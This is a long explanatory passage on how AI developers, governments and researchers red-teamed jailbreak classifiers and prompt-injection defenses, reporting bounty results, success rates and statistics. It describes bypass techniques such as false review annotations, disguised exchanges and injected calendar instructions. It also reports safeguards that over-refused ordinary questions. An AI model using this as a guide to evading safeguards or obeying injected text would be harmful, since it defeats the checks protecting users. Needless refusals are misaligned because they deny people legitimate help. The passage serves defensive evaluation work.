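The final system thus uses 3.5% as much compute as the previous classifiers, not 3.5% as much as the guarded model, so comparing 3.5% directly with 23.7% would greatly understate the improvement. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, which is a better figure to compare with 23.7%. It roughly matches 3.5% of 23.7%, which is 0.8%. The two overheads are still for different guarded models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute.

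### What they cost in refusals

The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to their first red teamers would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. The later 2025 version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the increase was not statistically significant.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the 2026 system flagged 0.05% of production traffic during a month-long shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from 0.38%. The improvement looks smaller in the table, at about 32%, because the researchers' own version of the previous design refused only 0.073%. The exchange classifier and the first cascade both refused less than the final system. However, the systems guarded different models, so small differences between these rates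 may not mean much.

Refusals are also spread unevenly across traffic, which an overall average doesn't show. Without classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of chemistry questions from real users, and the 2025 classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones had learned too little chemistry to tell difficult questions from dangerous ones.

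## What did the red teaming of Constitutional Classifiers find?

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers mainly by paying people to break them. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first test, but the prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be usable. Attackers found universal jailbreaks for four later versions. As of January 2026, Anthropic knew of none for the newest version.

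### The prototype bounty

In *Model safety bug bounty*, Anthropic invited outside researchers to attack a safeguard it had not yet deployed and offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks. From 800 applications, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, choosing most of them by having a language model score the applications for effort, skill and ethics. Of these, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

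The participants had two months to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could send prompts and see the replies, which made this a black-box test. It was also adaptive, because Sharma and colleagues told them how the system was designed and let them keep adjusting their attacks. An answer counted toward the reward if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants could resubmit each report once, after learning which answers had passed.

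Sharma and colleagues received 113 reports and analyzed 85, after removing those that were invalid, off-topic or replaced by a resubmission. No report had answers to all ten questions with half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, though nine had answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unguarded model's, the best report had answers to five questions, and the best participant got answers to six across all their reports. The program paid out $95,000.

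The questions varied widely in difficulty. At the half-detail standard, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest. A universal jailbreak has to work on the hardest questions too, so whether a test finds one can depend on which one or two hard questions it includes.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that it succeeded because of a bug in the software around the classifiers. The bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. They don't count the report as a universal jailbreak because the classifier had recognized the harmful text. But a real attacker would have kept that text, so the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak is true of the classifiers but doubtful for the whole system the participants tested. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues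 later warned that such bugs can work as jailbreaks however good the classifiers are.

The more serious limitation is the prototype's refusal rate of about 44%, which resulted from a deliberate decision to put robustness first. A classifier that blocks everything is perfectly secure, so the result shows that the method can stop skilled attackers when it also refuses a very large share of requests. It is much weaker evidence that a version people would be willing to use could stop them.

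### Estimating the hours

Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, or about 26 hours per active participant. They divided time into blocks of equal length and counted a participant as working during any block in which that person sent a query. They chose the block length whose estimates best matched the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey.

The 90% interval for participants' total hours runs from 3,242 to 7,417. To check it, Sharma and colleagues repeatedly fitted the method to some of the survey answers and predicted the rest. They had to widen the interval to nearly the full range of simulated values before it covered the true total 90% of the time. The interval still doesn't account for participants overstating their hours, which would make the whole estimate too high.

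### Grading by rubric

No one could grade these answers by trying them out, so Sharma and colleagues used rubrics. For each question, a language model listed the key facts that usually appear in the unguarded model's answers. Another model gave a submitted answer one point for each fact it contained. If the unguarded model scores 10 points on average, an answer with 5 points has half the detail.

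Rubric scores measure how many facts an answer contains, not whether those facts add up to usable instructions. When Sharma and colleagues read the high-scoring reports, they found many answers that touched on the right topics but left out what someone would need to act on them. They conclude that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. This is plausible, and would mean the scores overstate what attackers got. But the defense's own developers made this judgment, and they illustrate it with two of the submissions.

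Other features of the test could understate the danger. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may have missed some harmful answers. Participants also had little reason to improve an answer once it had half the unguarded model's detail, because that was enough to earn the reward. The low scores at the stricter standard may therefore partly reflect the prize rules. The later program described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues paid a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail.

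### Do partial jailbreaks matter?

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He argued that an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The prototype had failed at least nine times by that standard.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why partial success might be worth much less to an attacker. A weapons project has a number of steps, and all of them must succeed. A non-expert completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer, 50% of the time with half the detail, and 5% of the time otherwise. They assume an attacker about as good as their best participant, who gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest. The chance of completing a step is then

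0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77,

compared with 0.95 for someone using the unguarded model. Over ten steps, the chance of finishing the project falls from about 60% to 7%. Over 50 steps, it falls from 7.7% to about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues put the reduction for 50 steps at about five orders of magnitude.

This result assumes that one failed step ends the project. Sharma and colleagues concede that real people could recover from some errors by asking again. Suppose the attacker can retry each failed step once, with the same odds. The chance of completing each step rises from 77% to 94.7% with the safeguard and from 95% to 99.75% without it. Over 50 steps, the safeguard then reduces the chance of success by a factor of about 13, compared with tens of thousands under the original assumptions. The retry assumption is generous to the attacker, since someone who lacks a crucial detail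 will often fail again for the same reason. Still, Willison's objection is stronger for short projects and for attackers who can tell when something has gone wrong.

### The automated test of the cheaper version

Sharma and colleagues next built a version that used less compute and refused far fewer ordinary requests. They report no human red teaming of this version. They tested it with attacks that they generated automatically by combining known techniques, including some designed to get past classifiers. According to Anthropic, 86% of 10,000 such attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them.

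This was mostly a static test. Some of the attacks came from internal red teaming of earlier prototypes, but nobody adjusted them after seeing how this version responded. Sharma and colleagues had also tuned the blocking thresholds on their jailbreak dataset, which may have made the result look slightly better. At a success rate of 4.4%, about 440 of the 10,000 prompts still worked, though no single technique got answers to all ten target questions.

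Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved method to the prototype's broader subject matter. The resulting system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype, and let through fewer of the prompts participants had sent during the bounty. But participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and the researchers caution that the comparison may not be fully representative.

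### The public demonstration of February 2025

The first large human test at a practical refusal rate was probably the public demonstration that Anthropic ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. Anthropic describes the system only as a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by its new technique, but it covered chemical weapons, as did the classifiers that use less compute. Anyone could take part in the demonstration, which had eight levels with one question each. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer had enough detail to pass.

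On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. On February 9, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that one person had passed all eight but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025).

By the end, four participants had passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's jailbreak borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The remaining two participants' jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, more than it had promised, and published the results three days after the demonstration closed.

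Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. The number of participants is probably too low. Anthropic's chart shows that exactly 339 people passed the first question, so the count seems to leave out people who tried and never passed it. The other two totals are nearly the same as those Leike gave on February 9, so they may leave out some of the last day's attempts.

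The automated grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if they had been graded again. These errors probably did not change who won, because most participants resubmitted and Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

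Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier to beat than a deployed system would be. A real attacker has no grader and can check an answer only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration, whereas in deployment it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness. Both points are fair, but the demonstration lasted only a week, and an attacker with more at stake could spend months.

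### Four systems compared in 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report bounty tests of four systems. The oldest was their own version of the 2025 design, with separate input and output classifiers. The others were the single exchange classifier, the two-stage cascade and the production system, which combines a probe with a classifier. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

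The main measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the unguarded model's rubric score. The nine best reports from the prototype bounty got answers to at least seven of ten questions, and some of them might have met this standard.

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these rates. The last two columns of the table come from a separate calculation based on the paper's counts. The rates are per million queries to make them easier to read.

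| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval | Chance of so few if no better than the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | – |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 25% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 11% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 15% |

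The intervals assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. One observed event is compatible with a true average of 0.025 to 5.6 events, and 13 observed events are compatible with 6.9 to 22.2. Dividing these ranges by the number of queries gives the intervals in the table. The production system's interval overlaps most of the oldest system's interval.

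Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two rates differ, so a direct comparison is better. Attackers found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in the oldest and newest systems together, and 22.2% of the combined queries went to the newest. If the two were equally vulnerable, each discovery would have a 22.2% chance of falling on the newest system, which would make about three of the 14. The chance of one or none is

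0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15.

The one-sided p-value is 0.15, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The two rates suggest that the production system may well be about four times as robust as the oldest, but this test can't show it.

There is slightly stronger evidence that the newer designs are better as a group. All three read the answer together with the prompt, and they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries combined. The same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.045, but even this deserves some caution because the grouping was chosen after the results were in.

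### Why the real uncertainty is larger

Queries aren't independent. One person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, and several of the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system could have come from the same person or the same weakness. If so, the count contains less information than it would if the queries were independent, and the true intervals are wider than the calculated ones.

The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and sent about 198,000 queries, or nearly two a minute. Many of these were probably automated or small variations. A script that sends ten thousand useless prompts lowers the measured rate without making the system any safer. Some people seemed to be using the free access for other purposes, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries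 refused.

The tests also differed in the models they used and in their rules. The oldest system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two tests, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, and stopped counting queries against a credit limit. They also raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for attacks that answered fewer questions. Some of these changes would help attackers, and others might lead them to send more careless queries or leave partial successes unreported.

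Participants may also have gained experience from one test to the next, which would make a later system look worse than it was. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) said that people from a bounty ending in May 2025 would move on to a new one for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also compare how long the vulnerabilities took to find, based on the attackers' own reports. The single vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours, which they describe as the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems. This is weak evidence, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one even if the systems are equally hard to break. The average for the two-stage cascade was slightly longer, at 33 hours.

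### Why rare successes can still include a universal jailbreak

The success rate per query measures how often people succeed while they are still searching for a jailbreak. Once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, they can reuse it on many questions. Similarly, someone trying random codes on a four-digit lock succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, but can open the lock every time after finding the right code.

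Four universal jailbreaks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions with half the detail the unguarded model gives. The red teamers who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. The rate was 5.8 universal jailbreaks per million queries for the oldest system and 4.4 for the exchange classifier, close to the production system's rate of 5.1 high-risk vulnerabilities per million. The February demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in roughly 300,000 interactions.

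No one in the bounty got the production system to answer all eight questions, even in half the detail. But the test was small. If the production system had been as vulnerable to universal jailbreaks as the oldest system, the chance that all four of those found would be on the oldest is 0.778⁴, or about 37%.

An average over all attempts can also make a defense look strong because most attempts are weak. Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the prompts from the prototype bounty on several systems. The attack success rate was 0.5% with both classifiers, 2% with only the input classifier, and 14% for the ordinary model. The helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, gave a sufficiently detailed answer only about 16% of the time. Many of the prompts differed so much from the original questions that they were no longer requests for the harmful information.

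Getting past the classifiers can make the answers worse, too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied two attacks to harmless science questions from GPQA Diamond. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right without an attack, 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. These errors give some protection against an amateur who can't tell which answers are wrong. But the gap between the two attacks is large, and the researchers expect that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

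### Attackers outside the bounty

In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that a bounty on the first generation of classifiers had found one universal jailbreak, presumably referring to the February demonstration. That summary does not mention the four that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report for their version of the same design.

In the bounty, no single attack got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in detail similar to the unguarded model's. But according to a footnote, expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote doesn't identify the red teamers or give the number of jailbreaks they found or the time it took.

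In an earlier abstract of the paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented the two-stage cascade as the production-grade system and reported that no attack in more than 560,000 queries had drawn answers to all eight questions comparable in detail to an undefended model's. In the abstract of the version published at a 2026 conference, they make the same claim in almost the same words about the newer production system, which received about a third as many queries. For the first system, the claim was accurate about the bounty but a poor guide to what experts could do. They report no comparable attempt by outside experts to break the second.

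## Have deployed classifier safeguards held up in later and outside tests?

Government experts have found universal jailbreaks in every deployed AI system they tested, but the best-defended systems took hours to break instead of minutes. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under rules that required classifier safeguards. The rules, a level of protection called ASL-3, are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger protections as its models become more capable. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed ASL-3, but applied it as a precaution because it could not rule out the need.

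Anthropic meant the new protections only to keep the model from helping with long, end-to-end work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what people can do without language models. It did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only some questions, or to keep users from learning single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. It expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to respond by generating similar ones and training a new classifier on them.

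The classifiers are one part of a larger system. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks, pays outsiders who report universal ones, and hires contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of others. It exempts some users from the blocking after checking their organization and security practices.

### OpenAI's two-tier safeguard

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on the web. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it too applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution. A fast classifier first decides whether text concerns biology. If it does, a second model reasons about where the text falls in a written list of biological threats and whether the user may see it. The system checks users' messages, the agent's calls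 to outside tools and its final answers.

This is a cascade like Anthropic's, except that the first stage sorts by topic instead of by suspicion. Every biology question should reach the second stage, however innocent it looks, so an attacker can avoid that stage only by hiding that the question is about biology.

OpenAI published test results for each layer. The first layer is the agent's own safety training, and the agent responded safely to 87.9% of challenging prompts written by red teamers with relevant PhDs. The topic classifier caught 96.0% of biology-related text in a sample resembling real traffic. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a set of hard cases, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. If the layers failed independently, about 2% of the red teamers' prompts would get an unsafe answer past all of them. The real figure could be much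 higher, because an attacker can look for wording that defeats several layers at once, and OpenAI measured the rates on different test sets.

OpenAI made a stronger claim than Anthropic had. It wrote that, with these safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". The claim depends partly on the company's view that an attacker would have to keep consulting the model for weeks or months, which gives OpenAI time to notice and ban the account. A single successful jailbreak therefore would not refute the claim.

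The company also opened a bounty for universal jailbreaks of ChatGPT agent, in which selected researchers try to get answers to a series of questions with one strategy. For GPT-5.5, it offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). Testing ran from April 28 to July 27, 2026, and covered only the model in OpenAI's Codex desktop application.

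These terms are stricter than Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak, which lets the attacker adapt the strategy to each question. An attacker who needed a slightly different prompt for the fifth question would not win the main prize, although OpenAI offered smaller awards for partial success.

### Tests by two governments

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test AI systems under voluntary agreements with developers. Both had far more access than bounty participants. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received early versions of its classifiers, models with and without safeguards, design documents and lists of known weaknesses. They could also see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a change to a failed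 attack had brought it closer to success.

They found several universal jailbreaks, some before deployment and some after. Anthropic patched a weakness that let attackers pass the classifiers with false annotations, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the text. Another jailbreak disguised whole exchanges, and Anthropic responded by redesigning the safeguard instead of blocking that one attack. Anthropic does not describe the new design there. Four months later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published the exchange classifier, which reads answers together with prompts and was built to resist attacks of this general kind.

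The UK institute began testing OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes repeated rounds in which the institute attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The testers could read the monitor's reasoning and switch off individual protections. They submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, policy enforcement and classifier training. Some flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful text in or out unchecked, much like the software bug in Anthropic's first bounty.

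By the end of this period, developing a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, and it argues that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. The argument is reasonable, but it also implies that the institute could still find such jailbreaks after months of repairs. Neither company states how many known weaknesses remained when it released a model.

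CAISI's best-known finding at OpenAI concerned computer security, not harmful answers. CAISI combined two software flaws in ChatGPT agent with an attack on the model itself, and about half of its attempts could take over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. A company can therefore repair a live service quickly, although retraining a classifier may well take longer than fixing ordinary software.

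### From ten minutes to seven hours

The most widely cited measurement of progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older system, while experts had to develop a new attack for the newer one, which took more than 7 hours, or roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

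The comparison covers only two systems. The institute doesn't name them or say whether they came from the same company, so part of the difference could be due to the developer rather than the generation. The comparison also measures only the time to a first successful attack. Once the experts had an attack on the newer system, it worked about as well as the earlier attack had on the older one.

Protection is also much weaker outside biology. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that his red team at the institute needed five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies may add a monitor for one kind of misuse and rely on the model's own training for others. Subjects with few harmless uses may also be easier to guard, because the developer can block more without annoying ordinary users.

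More capable models were not clearly harder to break. In data from a public contest, the institute found that models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness to attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defenses.

Later results are similar. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic had already said in 2025 that it was using a jailbreak from an automated system built by government testers to improve its safeguards. In spring 2026, the institute's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

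### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI tested models through the same paid interfaces that ordinary developers use. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer assembled the other 500. The test included 72 questions on each of five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

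They call a jailbreak universal if it gets harmful answers to at least 75% of the questions in one domain. The table shows how many universal jailbreaks they found in each company's flagship model in June and July 2026, and the estimated cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | Random, out of 1,000 | Expert-chosen, out of 500 | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
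| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |

The previous flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defenses, beginning with the classifiers around Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. This is plausible, but they tested each system as a whole, so they can't say how much the classifiers contributed. Refusal training, for example, may account for part of the gap.

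The test was also static. The testers deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, partly because running them on every question would have been too expensive. The chatbot that the UK institute broke in about six hours was probably GPT-5.5, which resisted all 1,500 fixed attacks a few weeks later. The two tests used different standards and subjects, and OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in between, but the results fit the usual pattern of adaptive attacks succeeding where fixed ones fail.

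Even for fixed attacks, finding no successes in a sample doesn't rule out many successes overall. If 1,000 random combinations include no universal jailbreak, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The automated grading may also have hidden some successes. It missed 23.6% of the answers that human graders judged harmful. At that rate, an attack that got a harmful answer to every question would score about 76%, barely above the 75% needed to count as universal. In biology, the automated grading missed about a third, so the same attack would score about 67% and fail to qualify. This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, since an attack that draws out very detailed answers should be easier to grade correctly. Timm and colleagues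 argue that the errors don't affect the comparison between models, but most of the harmful answers they used to measure the errors came from Gemini and Grok.

In WIRED, Google's Rohin Shah objected to a comparison of this kind, pointing out that jailbreaks differ in severity and that such results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security. Timm and colleagues present their test only as a minimum standard, which a model can meet and still be insecure. Failing the test is strong evidence that a model is insecure, because an attacker could repeat the result with only a small budget and known techniques.

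### What OpenAI reported in 2026

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations for signs of cyber misuse, an approach similar to Anthropic's probe. If the activations look suspicious, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to continue, according to the security company NeuralTrust. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which NeuralTrust says used over 700,000 GPU hours.

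OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the models' own refusals, not the classifiers around them. Timm and colleagues found no universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol with all its safeguards in place. Their attacks differed from OpenAI's, but the two results together suggest that the outer safeguards were blocking much of what the model would have answered.

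OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks against new versions to check that earlier fixes still work. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially dangerous. A jailbreak that works from a new account may therefore fail from one with a suspicious history, so a tester's results depend on the type of account they use.

### Patches, bans and review

Mądry and colleagues could not change their CIFAR-10 network after they released it, and anyone can keep attacking the same file without the developers noticing. A company that runs a language model on its own servers, however, can retrain a classifier, close an account or have someone read a suspicious conversation. Sharma and colleagues point out that developers can also add rules to the classifiers' constitution and generate more training data when a new kind of attack appears.

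A successful attack on such a system therefore matters less if it takes a long time to find, if the company can see much of the attacker's work, and if the company fixes the flaw quickly. In Anthropic's bounty on its older design, participants sent about 53,000 queries for every high-risk vulnerability they found. If only one query in a thousand led to a ban, an attacker working at that rate would lose about 50 accounts for each vulnerability. A skilled attacker would need far fewer queries, but would still have to avoid detection for hours.

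These advantages have limits. Companies can investigate only what their monitoring flags, so an undetected attack may keep working for a long time. An attacker can spread the work over many accounts, develop the attack on another model or get a finished one from someone else. OpenAI lists multiple accounts and account takeovers among the threats it planned for. A patch also cannot remove answers that the attacker has already saved. This matters most when a few answers are enough, and less for the long weapons projects that both companies have in mind.

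None of this helps once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can then remove the monitors and no one can patch their copies. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If those estimates are right, a safeguard mainly delays the point at which dangerous help becomes easy for many people to get, which gives governments and other defenders time to prepare. The delay may be even shorter if a comparable closed model has weak safeguards, because an attacker blocked by one company can try another.

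### Why outsiders find the claims hard to check

A safeguard that can be patched is also harder to study. Users of a commercial model have no fingerprint like the one that let entrants in Mądry and colleagues' contests check whether the network had changed. If a jailbreak stops working, an outsider often can't tell whether the company fixed the underlying weakness, blocked that particular wording or flagged the account. Timm and colleagues give the week in which they tested each model, which helps, but a later researcher may be testing a different system under the same name.

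Unofficial testing is also risky, because OpenAI bans users who try to use its agent to create biological threats, and a researcher's attempts may look the same as an attacker's. Official testers avoid this problem, but they depend on access that companies grant voluntarily. Much of what they learn stays private because a detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards report internal, and Timm and colleagues give their unredacted results only to developers, governments and approved researchers.

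Readers therefore often depend on the developer to learn how an outside test went. When CAISI and the UK institute finished their work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, referred readers to the two companies' posts for the security improvements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since also agreed to let CAISI test unreleased models, and the center has completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Some of these assessments used models with deliberately reduced safeguards, so they measured the models' capabilities rather than how well their safeguards hold.

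## Why did most other language-model defenses fall to adaptive attacks?

Developers have mostly tested language-model defenses on existing attacks, which reveals little about how well the defenses withstand an attacker who can keep rewriting a prompt until it works. In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. They adapted known kinds of attack to each defense and used plenty of computation.

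They tested ten of the twelve defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read on a user's behalf. For example, an assistant listing the people at a meeting might obey a note in the calendar entry that tells it to email a stranger first. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak.

### Twelve defenses in four families

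Prompting defenses add to the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds a passage optimized to prevent harmful answers. Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) change the model itself. Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate attack detectors.

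Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word and ignore the suspicious text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action.

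Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools such as email and calendars. The fixed attack in the table is the benchmark's standard template. The adaptive attack is an automated search that uses up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios. All rows are for Gemini 2.5 Pro except the MetaSecAlign row, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model.

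| Defense | Family | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | prompting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | prompting | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | training | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Protect AI | filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
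| PIGuard | filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The fixed-attack rates are the re-testers' own measurements, and developers' published figures could be lower. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, had reported 2%.

The other four defenses did no better on their own benchmarks. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it and made the guarded model do a task other than its assigned one. The model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defense.

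PIGuard did least badly on Gemini, but the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defense. Some of PIGuard's robustness may therefore come from blocking too much. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would be even this robust if tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

Hiding how a defense works added little protection. On the Llama 3.3 model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design.

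The results for GPT-5 Mini show how a fixed test can mislead. The standard template never worked on this model, even without a defense, so any defense would have had a 0% attack success rate. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time without a defense and between 47% and 81% of the time with one. Spotlighting had the lowest rate on GPT-5 Mini but made almost no difference on Gemini. Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs to raise all of these rates.

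The tests left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text, so an injected instruction can't add a step. The attack could not have succeeded against such systems in most of the scenarios. These systems can handle only a limited range of tasks, but because they weren't tested, the twelve results don't show that every kind of defense fails.

### The human contest

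Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, then revise their text and try again, and between them they beat all 40 challenges.

They did this without knowing which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. These attacks were therefore only partly adaptive by a strict definition, because people adjusted them to what they saw rather than to a known design.

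The human participants together succeeded on all 29 scenarios that both they and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants each attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

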